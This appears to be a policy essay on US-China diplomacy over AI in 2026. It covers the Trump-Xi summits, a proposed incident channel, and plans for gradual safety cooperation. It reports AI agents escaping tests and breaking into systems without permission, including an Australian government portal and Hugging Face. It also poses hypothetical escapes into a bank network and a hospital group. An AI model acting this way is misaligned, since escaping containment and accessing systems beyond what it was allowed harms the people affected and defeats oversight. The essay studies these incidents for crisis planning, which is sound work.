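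Enforcement by the coalition would reassure both sides only if its members were willing to punish the United States as well as China, which is hard to imagine. Many Pax Silica members want assurances that they will keep access to American models, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. The Dutch government has limited ASML's sales to China under American pressure. The Chinese government would expect such countries to enforce an agreement against China but excuse American violations.

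### A willing coalition or the two powers first

Supporters of a coalition of willing governments can point out that it doesn't have to wait for the United States and China. Its members can agree on what counts as an incident, compare tests and hold companies to common standards, and the two countries can adopt the results later. Supporters can cite Britain, which stayed out of the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951 and joined in 1973, once it was clear that the Community worked.

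The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is a less encouraging precedent. Most of the world's governments joined it after 1997 without the United States, Russia or China, and the trade in mines almost stopped. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty after Russia used mines heavily in Ukraine. The ban was acceptable to them only while Russia seemed unlikely to attack. A coalition that stopped training large models while others continued might face the same pressure much sooner.

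The distribution of computing power is a reason to start with the United States and China. According to the UN panel's first report, about 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China. A limit on training accepted by every other country would therefore cover about a tenth of that computing power. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports British leadership but concludes that Britain needs both countries to take part. The Brookings participants likewise expected little from the UN unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models.

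Two earlier agreements offer some support for this order. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain wrote the nuclear test ban of 1963, and more than a hundred other countries joined. France and China refused and went on testing in the atmosphere for years, but the treaty survived because the countries with the largest arsenals belonged to it. Similarly, the climate pledges China and the United States made in 2014 made the Paris Agreement easier to reach.

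If other governments wait for the United States and China to agree, a dispute over Taiwan could delay safety work everywhere. The two powers might also agree on terms that protect their own lead and do little for countries that face the same cyberattacks with fewer defences.

Whether to start with a coalition or with the two powers probably depends on what governments are trying to agree on. A coalition can begin with testing models and reporting incidents, which are worth doing even if a country does them alone. Limits on training need the two powers from the start, along with the countries that make the chips. The *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), a Cambridge paper based on 714 policy documents by international organisations, reaches a similar view. It recommends cooperating in one field at a time instead of seeking agreement on broad principles first.

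Beijing may still see even a modest coalition as a bloc if its members write the standards without China. The testing institutes could reduce that risk by inviting Chinese testers to a joint exercise on something harmless, such as how reliably a model follows instructions in different languages. WAICO's council could admit a few of the network's members as observers in return.

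## May to December 2026: three Trump–Xi meetings and a dialogue on AI

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the Beijing meeting, American and Chinese officials had not held formal talks on AI since Geneva, two years earlier. By at least one side's account, each meeting produced something on AI, but none produced limits on what either country may build.

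### Beijing: an agreement to talk

The visit came at a bad time. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that the US State Department had sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. The Treasury had sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, and Beijing had told companies not to comply. Two days before Trump landed, federal prosecutors unsealed charges against a California mayor, accusing her of acting as an illegal agent of China.

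The White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), includes 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and new boards for trade and investment, but it doesn't mention AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the AI talks on television. He said the two governments would discuss how to make sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported.

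On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed to a reporter that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He did not say when it would be held or who would take part.

### Washington: one agreement in two versions

US and Chinese trade negotiators discussed AI the weekend before Xi's state visit in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid and constructive. According to Berkowitz, Bessent concentrated on getting an incident channel. Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September, and over the next two days each government published its own account of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both accounts.

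| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| What they did | "established" a dialogue | agreed "on the establishment" of a dialogue |
| Its name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

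The passages are so similar that officials probably negotiated the wording together. Both mention a "next" exchange, although the dialogue was new, perhaps because the negotiators counted their weekend talks as the first. The dates differ slightly, so a meeting on 20 October would have fit the American version but not the Chinese one.

The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When a reporter asked about this on 26 September, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, and that everyone could keep discussing the matter and look for consensus. The spokesperson did not agree to the new term, and Chinese officials kept writing "AI".

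For now the two names mean the same thing. But a later American government could use the narrower meaning that most researchers give "SI" and argue that it had no duty to report an accident with an ordinary model because this was not an "SI incident". The episode also suggests that the White House may present Chinese courtesy as consent, which matters when only the American side has described an agreement.

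Xi complained indirectly about export controls during the talks. He said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He also wanted them to work together to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. According to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it.

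During the same summit, however, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His reluctance limits what American negotiators can offer. They can compare safety tests with their Chinese counterparts, but would find it hard to promise that American companies will have to pass them.

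Each government had also recently treated warnings about AI as a trick to help the other. Trump called fears that AI could threaten humanity a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for stricter regulation and said it would need cooperation between Washington and Beijing, though he also wanted to stop China from becoming the dominant AI power. Chinese officials and state media accused him of fearmongering to help the United States. The two governments nonetheless agreed a few weeks later to discuss risks, which was a small achievement.

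### What the incident channel leaves open

Some commentators compared the new channel to the Cold War hotline. But Berkowitz points out that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each government would have to tell the other.

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and within hours gets into a Chinese bank's computers. Something similar happened in June, when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. The company will probably find out first. Somebody then has to decide whether the company must tell the US government, and whether the US government must tell the Chinese government before it knows what went wrong. If the agent has looked around the bank's network but taken nothing, American officials may think the incident too small to report.

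Neither government has said publicly which agency will staff the channel or whether anyone will answer at night. A technical expert in Beijing could help the bank disconnect the right machines, while a duty diplomat might only be able to take a message. The September texts also don't settle whether the recipient of a warning must reply, or whether a government may keep and use what it learns from one. To help the bank, the Americans might have to describe the software flaw their agent used, and Chinese hackers could then use it too.

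Military systems are another gap. The two governments separately agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News, but Beijing's one-page statement had few details. If a Chinese naval drone malfunctioned near an American ship, officials might not know which arrangement applied.

A duty to warn also changes what silence means. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a Chinese network, and they believe that 70% of such intrusions are accidents and 30% are attacks. If Washington reports half of all accidents, and never pretends that an attack is one, the chance that an unreported intrusion is an attack is

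0.30/(0.30 + 0.35) ≈ 46%.

If Washington reports 90% of accidents, the chance rises to

0.30/(0.30 + 0.07) ≈ 81%.

So a missing warning is more dangerous when the channel usually works. The warning might be missing only because a company hadn't noticed that its agent had escaped.

Beijing also has to believe the warnings it gets. Suppose 30% of intrusions are attacks and the rest are accidents, and Washington reports 90% of accidents but also disguises half of its attacks as accidents. An intrusion that came with a warning would then have a 19% chance of being an attack (0.15/(0.15 + 0.63)). These numbers are invented, but they show why the two governments need to agree on duties and evidence as well as a hotline.

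The 1963 hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union began operating ten weeks after they signed the agreement for it. On 10 November 2026, more than six weeks after the Washington summit, Bessent still described the AI channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. The AI channel had not yet taken longer than the hotline, though the 1963 agreement had already specified the equipment to install.

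### Bessent's speech and the chip rule

Bessent spoke that day to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected officials to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. His agenda had grown since May, when he talked about keeping models away from non-state actors. But the September texts mention neither pre-release testing nor human judgment, and he presented the exchange as his expectation, not a Chinese promise.

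He also warned against illusions, saying that the two countries' interests and methods would not always match. Xi had asked in September that they not guard against each other, but Bessent was proposing that they do so while also talking about safety.

Six days later, on 16 November, the Commerce Department announced its limits on the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. The limits cost American chipmakers and data centre operators some business, which makes them a more expensive step than any Washington had taken for the dialogue. A Chinese official looking for costly signals would have seen in them how much Washington was willing to give up to protect its lead.

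Beijing threatened countermeasures but went ahead with the meeting, a more restrained response than its reaction to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. However, Xi was hosting the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen, and turning away his most important guest would have embarrassed him. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two presidents held hands and briefly hugged but did not resolve their disputes over chips and export controls.

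### Shenzhen: an agreement only one side has described

On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on a rule for military AI. His wording of the rule varied in the quotes AsiaOne published. He said humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later he said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

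These statements would lead to different rules. Under the first, a human would have to take part even when a warship's software decides whether to shoot down one incoming missile. The last applies only to the launch of major operations, so a general could satisfy it by approving an attack by a thousand drones and then letting software choose their targets.

China's account of the meeting doesn't include this rule. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and ensure that the technology "always remains under human control". The passage doesn't mention weapons or armies, and it presents this as Xi's view, not as something the two presidents agreed on.

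Bessent may have turned this general remark into a military commitment, much as the White House had said in September that Xi agreed to the term "super intelligence". But official summaries also leave out real agreements. The White House omitted AI from its May fact sheet, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue only when asked. A Chinese spokesperson could likewise confirm the Shenzhen point if asked.

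Beijing may have had a reason to keep quiet. That week it was preparing for the first meeting between the Chinese, Russian and American presidents, also in Shenzhen, and Russia had opposed similar language on nuclear weapons. A spokeswoman announced the meeting in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*. This is speculation, and without Chinese confirmation the Shenzhen understanding is better evidence of what Washington wants than of what China has promised.

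If Beijing confirms it, the understanding would cover much more than Biden and Xi's promise in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. It would also count against the view of Chris McGuire, the former White House official who could think of no other military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up. But Bessent spoke of a human being "involved", which is weaker than the human "control" over a decision that Biden and Xi promised. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the rule would work. Outsiders couldn't verify it anyway, because any record of whether a human approved an attack would be inside a military command system.

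### The exchange due in November

The only promise with a date in the September agreement was that the two governments would hold another exchange on AI in or before November. There seems to be no public report that they did, and no list of delegates.

The two governments may have met quietly, or they may have decided that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen counted as the dialogue, since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance it. A brief exchange between presidents would be a poor substitute for what he had described, because officials can't compare methods for testing models on the sidelines of a summit. The dialogue may also have been delayed. If so, the chip rule is an obvious possible cause, but the presidents had also left their staffs less than two months to find delegates and agree on an agenda. After the Geneva talks in 2024, both governments published accounts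 of what they had discussed, so the silence this time makes a full meeting of delegations less likely.

### What the agreements cost

| Outcome | Who has confirmed it | What it cost | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue promised in May | Both governments | Officials' time | Whether talks begin |
| Dialogue set up in September | Both, under different names | Officials' time | Whether the November exchange took place |
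| Incident channel | Both | Very little before the first warning | Whether it opens, but probably not how either side uses it |
| Memorandum on military crises | Both | Very little | Whether they sign it |
| Human involvement in major military actions | Only the United States | Nothing until someone defines "involved" | Nothing |

An exploitative state could have agreed to everything in this table. By the standards of Kydd's model, the steps are too small to reveal intentions, so neither government has much reason to trust the other more than it did in April. One possible exception is Trump's agreement to talk to China about AI. Bowen's study of Soviet reassurance found that American officials paid attention to the risks leaders ran at home. Trump had said that beating China mattered most in AI, so agreeing to talks was slightly awkward for him, but it doesn't seem to have put him in much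 political danger.

The pace is more encouraging than the content. In 2023 and 2024, Biden and Xi took six months to turn a promise of talks into a single meeting, and no second one followed. This time, Trump and Xi took about four months to turn a vague promise into a named dialogue, a date and an incident channel. The method resembles Osgood's, in which small steps lead to larger ones, but it works only if each government carries out one step before announcing the next, and so far both have been better at announcing steps than at carrying them out.

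### Different views of the same events

Senators disagreed about the talks, but not along party lines. After the May summit, James Lankford, a Republican, told Semafor that the two countries needed to discuss limits because both faced threats from AI. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted to see the details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, thought the two countries were "more competing than cooperating" and doubted that China could be trusted. He also feared technology theft, a concern that applies more to the exchange of testing methods that Bessent later proposed than to the incident channel.

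Chinese commentators put more weight on the process. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, called personal diplomacy important. He saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis arrangements as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". On 28 September, Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Bessent wanted dialogue to manage risks while the United States stayed ahead, whereas a dialogue that advances AI might also help China get the chips and knowledge it lacks.

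ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), an introduction to a discussion among China specialists, credits the September meeting with launching the dialogue but says it left competition over technology unresolved. Berkowitz saw the agreement as an American admission that China is a serious competitor.

Wang's view is the easiest to test, because it depends on whether working-level contacts continue between summits. The trade teams' September discussion of AI supports his view, but the lack of any public sign of a November exchange counts against it for now. The contacts run through trade negotiators, who have an incentive to spend their time on tariffs rather than AI.

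### What is left for Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade will probably take up most of the meeting. They still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens to their tariff truce. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

According to Xinhua, the two governments agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an "action plan" for their wider relationship. They have not said what it will contain, but it could cover AI. They could easily include a date for the next exchange on AI and the name of the agency that answers the incident channel, and outsiders could check both within weeks. If the Chinese account of the Miami meeting mentions military AI, it could show whether Xi agreed to what Bessent described.

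## Plans from 2025 and 2026 for cooperating step by step

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI but did not say what officials should do in it. Researchers in both countries had many suggestions, some from early 2025. Nearly all begin with small steps, but they differ over whether those steps should lead to limits on AI or are worth taking even if nothing follows.

### Exchanges without a bargain

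The least demanding plan requires no promises from either government. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls it "AI safety in parallel". Each government makes AI safer at home to protect its own people, whatever the other does, and the two share what they learn. Americans could explain how they test whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade its operators. Chinese officials, who have been registering and testing models for several years, could explain how they do it. Neither side would trade safety measures for chips, and if Chinese officials want to discuss only chips, Sheehan thinks the American side should walk away.

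He thinks this requires no trust. The meetings would show each side how well the other understands the dangers, because an official who can explain in detail why a test fails has probably run it. But a country could learn that its rival understands the dangers and still not know the rival's intentions, as with the memos that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams exchanged. Strict rules at home might reveal more about those intentions, if McManus and her coauthors are right about domestic signals.

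MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, adopt Sheehan's idea and add details. Technical experts from government agencies would meet often and start with a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors such as defective code that could cripple essential services. They would compare methods of testing for these dangers before release and of reducing them. They could also work on the security of open-weight models, a problem neither country has solved. The United States would not use the talks to press China to stop publishing such models, and China would not get access to American models.

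Red lines and limits on releases might follow, but only after the meetings had restored "a minimum level of trust". In July MacCarthy and Schonander thought a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was too much to expect from the next phase. Two months later the governments agreed to an incident channel, though without red lines, so they may be willing to move a little faster than this plan assumes.

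Keeping chips out of the talks is easier to recommend than to do. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, a proposal from Tsinghua University, Xiao (2026) asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. Washington announced its rule on rented chips three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen.

### A standing dialogue on incidents

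Godek and Elmgren want a permanent body, the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. Officials would use it to agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, regularly exchange information about them and about each country's rules, set up procedures for warning each other, and review incidents together afterwards. Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, with subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry under it. The two governments would introduce the arrangement in phases.

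The functions support each other. An official who has spent a year agreeing on definitions with a Chinese colleague will find it easier to call that colleague in a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking before they need it. The plan is weakest on military AI in the physical world, such as a malfunctioning drone. Godek and Elmgren would handle such incidents by adapting the maritime talks and the defence telephone link, which have failed in several crises.

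Xiao suggests starting even more simply, with each relevant agency naming an emergency contact. This could later grow into a fuller crisis arrangement, and a joint technical group would meet regularly to compare tests and incident reports. Xiao works for a university centre and can't commit the Chinese government to anything. Still, the first step is easier to agree on because a Chinese and an American plan propose almost the same one.

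### From declarations to verified limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes the strictest limits of these plans. Its final treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips. An appendix describes six stages for reaching that treaty, presented as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation.

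1. The two presidents declare that they will avoid certain uses of AI and will not be the first to use it for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Their governments start tracking chips and researching verification.
2. Senior officials get secure lines to each other. Each year the governments confidentially disclose what their most consequential AI systems can do, what hardware they use, and where the data centres are. Model weights and algorithms stay secret. Each side also gives notice of very large training runs.
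3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Governments use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely.
6. They put the solutions into practice.

The treaty at the end has a serious gap, because the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory. Inspecting a suspicious site needs the consent of every member of an Executive Council, and those two countries are its first members. The Stockholm rules of 1986 gave the inspected state no such veto.

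RAND, an American research organisation, has also written a plan for a government that isn't ready to start cooperating. According to Society Speaks' summary, *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), the plan assumes that keeping future engagement with China possible serves American interests, and it proposes five lines of effort to keep it possible.

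RAND's earlier commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives a historical reason to prepare. During the Cold War, the United States shared technology for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. Experts from the two countries already had a history of contact. Conditions also favoured sharing the technology with China and Pakistan, but a lack of earlier contact hindered this. On this view, meetings are useful even if experts only repeat what they agree on, because the experts will already know each other if their governments later want to cooperate further.

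### What would lead to the next step

| Plan | First step | What each side reveals at first | What might follow | What would lead to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheehan | Safety work at home, with shared lessons | How it tests and regulates AI | Binding agreements, as a bonus | Changes in the technology |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Regular meetings of technical experts | How it tests for a few dangers | Red lines, limits on releases | A minimum of trust |
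| Godek and Elmgren | A standing dialogue | Its definitions, incidents and rules | Warnings and joint reviews | A phased schedule |
| RAND | Contact between experts | Very little | Closer cooperation on safety | A decision in Washington |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | A declaration by the presidents | Some information on chips | Disclosures, then verified limits | No condition given |

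The last column is the vaguest. Officials can't easily tell when they have "a minimum level of trust", so if a plan relies on it, either side can say it is too soon.

Governments can learn much more about each other's intentions from some early steps than from others. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20% chance that Beijing is security-seeking rather than exploitative. Each year the two sides test their incident line, and Washington expects a security-seeking government to answer promptly 95% of the time and an exploitative one 90% of the time. After three years of prompt answers, Washington should raise its estimate only to about 23%. If they instead exchanged lists of data centres each year, Washington might expect an accurate list 90% of the time from a security-seeking government and 60% of the time from an exploitative one. Three accurate lists would then raise the estimate to about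 46%.

The percentages are invented, but the difference is real. An exploitative state gives up almost nothing by answering a telephone, while providing an accurate list makes it harder for that state to hide a training run. The disclosures in the second stage of *An International Agreement* are therefore the first step in any of these plans from which a government could learn much about its rival's intentions. A usable condition for moving to the next stage might be that the lists have matched satellite images for two years in a row.

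### An accident in a hospital network

Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent that searches for software flaws. The agent escapes, gets into the network of a 14-hospital group in Ohio and locks the patient records. Surgeons postpone operations and ambulances have to go to other hospitals.

The governments have not yet said who will staff their incident channel. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the US State Department run the American end with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government. China's foreign ministry would run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator.

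Suppose hospitals abroad notice what they assume is a ransom attack, and four hours later a company discovers that the traffic came from its own AI agent. The company may hesitate to report this because the regulator that needs to know can also punish it. RAND noted in 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations required some kind of incident reporting, but even with such a rule, a frightened manager may spend half a day looking for another explanation.

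Once Chinese officials know, they have to decide whether to warn Washington. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a single event in which an AI system endangers life or property and which needs an urgent, large-scale response. An event affecting fourteen hospitals would qualify, though one affecting a single clinic might not. But warnings are voluntary under Elmgren and Koh's plan. Beijing might hope the Americans never trace the agent, and might fear that an admission would lead to sanctions on Chinese AI companies.

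Suppose admitting the accident would do Beijing 1 unit of harm, and staying silent and being found out would do 5. Beijing is better off warning if it thinks the chance of being found out is above 20%. If it expects Washington to punish even an honest warning, so that admitting the accident would do 4 units of harm, it is better off staying silent unless that chance is above 80%. An understanding that neither government will punish a prompt warning could therefore help more than a faster connection. An American president could offer this, but would have trouble getting Congress to respect it after patients had died.

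When the warning arrives, CAISI's engineers will want to know how to stop the agent, which flaw it used and whether other copies are running. Chinese officials will probably answer the first question quickly. They may hesitate to identify the flaw, because their own hackers might be using it and because revealing it would show how capable the model is. The Americans have secrets to protect too. The records that would help the company's engineers also show how American hospitals defend themselves, and intelligence agencies won't want to reveal what they can see inside Chinese networks.

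The White House will instead want to know whether the Chinese government ordered this. Elmgren and Koh keep questions of blame out of the channel so that engineers can work, and they would handle clearly hostile acts by a state elsewhere. That makes sense when the facts are clear, but in the first hours they won't be. If Washington stopped using the channel as soon as it suspected an attack, it would lose the best source of evidence that there had been none. The two governments should probably agree to keep the channel open until engineers have settled the technical questions, whatever their leaders suspect.

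By noon, reporters are asking who caused the event. Beijing would like a statement that doesn't mention China. Washington can't hide the origin for long, but if it calls the event an accident and later finds otherwise, it will look naive. Elmgren and Koh recommend a standard form for warnings. The governments could also draft a public statement in advance, saying that an AI system had malfunctioned, that they were in contact, and that they were still investigating.

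At the review weeks later, Washington will want the agent's instructions and the company's records of earlier safety tests as evidence that this was an accident. The company will worry about its trade secrets. The American side may not want to describe the damage fully, because that would show other attackers which hospital systems are weakest. A realistic result is modest, such as a promise that companies will test agents of this kind only on computers with no outside connection. The naval reviews after 1972 produced similarly modest but worthwhile changes.

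The accident would look like a broken promise if both governments had already declared hospitals off limits, as in the first stage of *An International Agreement* or in Xiao's proposal to name protected kinds of infrastructure. Beijing would then have more reason to explain itself quickly.

### Which safety knowledge governments can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four dangers of working with a rival on AI safety. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by planting a back door. The paper argues that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification research and common protocols than on shared infrastructure and joint testing.

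Verification mostly confirms claims that a developer has already made. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used doesn't help anyone train a better model. A rival who helped design the method might leave themselves a way to cheat, but the two sides could reduce this risk by publishing the design and paying outsiders to find flaws. Protocols are even easier to cooperate on, because they record what both sides already know.

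Testing is harder to share because a good tester tries to get the most out of a model. Telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their answers on many tasks, and some developers then built the instruction into their products. A hard test also gives developers a score to aim at, and RAND adds that they could use a test of hacking skill to train that skill into a model. Even research into models' inner workings has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, and such designs would particularly help Chinese companies that are short of chips.

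| Usually safe to share | Safe only in part | Better kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of incidents and forms for reporting them | How to organise a test, without its questions | Questions that test for weapons skills |
| Experience of running a testing institute | Standards for protecting model weights, without one's own security measures | Techniques for getting the most out of a model |
| Ways to confirm how much computing power someone used | Software for running tests | Unrepaired software flaws |
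| Tests for false or biased answers | Causes of past accidents | Details of national infrastructure |

The topics that look most promising politically are among the hardest to share technical information about. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people from unofficial AI safety talks to rate twelve topics for value and feasibility. The highest combined scores went to AI's role in chemical, biological and nuclear threats, controls against biological misuse, dangers from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. The former officials gave only nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair open-source software a better than even chance of progress. The sample is very small and came mostly from Kimmel's own contacts, but Xiao also thinks misuse by non-state actors is the most promising topic. Governments could discuss which requests a model should refuse and how they check that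 it does, without sharing the underlying biology.

Sheehan suggests that, in doubtful cases, if a technique makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even an adversary should probably have it. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure safety that precisely, and small gains add up. Twenty techniques that each made a model 2% more capable would together make it almost 50% more capable.

A rival may also respond to safer AI by using it more. If a technique cuts accidents per use by 25%, total accidents still rise if the rival uses the system over a third more often. American officials similarly feared that better locks on Pakistan's nuclear weapons would encourage it to keep them closer to ready for launch.

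Unlike most of the concessions Osgood had in mind, shared knowledge can't be taken back. Washington can restore a tariff if Beijing cheats, but it can't withdraw a technique that Chinese engineers have already learned. The first exchanges should therefore cover knowledge that would do no harm if relations later collapsed.

### Four objections

Talks may never lead to limits on AI. Kimmel concedes that both governments may have reasons to talk without acting, such as wanting to look responsible or to add an item to a summit statement. Sheehan argues that the exchanges are worthwhile if they make AI safer in each country, even without a treaty. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that rules for civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all began with narrow, practical steps. Those examples show that small steps can grow, but making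 airliners safer doesn't put a country behind its rivals, as limiting AI training could. Limits on training are more like the limits on missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to nine years after setting up their 1963 hotline.

Nine years would be far too long for AI. At the rate of improvement that Parshall assumes, a secret training run that needs 19,800 chips today would need only about 730 after three years of preliminary steps. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that even a modest set of technical and political channels will take one to two years to emerge.

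Governments would do best to prepare later steps while taking the early ones. They can start counting chips and testing verification equipment now, as *An International Agreement* proposes for its first stage, without agreeing on any limit. If a crisis then made them want a limit, this preparation would save years, though it wouldn't shorten the argument over what the limit should be.

Companies hold most of the information. Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority in both the United States and China. CAISI knows the leading American models well but can't stop a release, and its tests are voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. China's internet regulator can require security assessments, but the country has no specialised government body for judging the most advanced models. The Chinese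 network that most resembles CAISI is a group of institutes and does no testing of its own.

Godek and Elmgren propose including industry in the subgroups, and Kimmel proposes that the US government ask for public comments on what the talks should cover, as it did for its new trade board with China. Both ideas would help officials ask better questions, but neither would make companies report embarrassing accidents. Each government probably needs to legally require those reports at home before it can promise the other much.

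Finally, a rival may learn more than it shares. American researchers have worked on the safety of advanced models for longer, so China would probably gain more from technical exchanges at first. RAND thinks a lead of even a few months could matter, and *An International Agreement* estimates that the nearest Chinese company is only about six months behind. But China has more experience registering models and requiring incident reports, which American officials could study without copying its censorship. Chinese technology can also help American companies. When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it, according to Xiao. Washington can limit its losses by starting with definitions, incident forms and lessons from past accidents, and by stopping if Chinese officials only listen.
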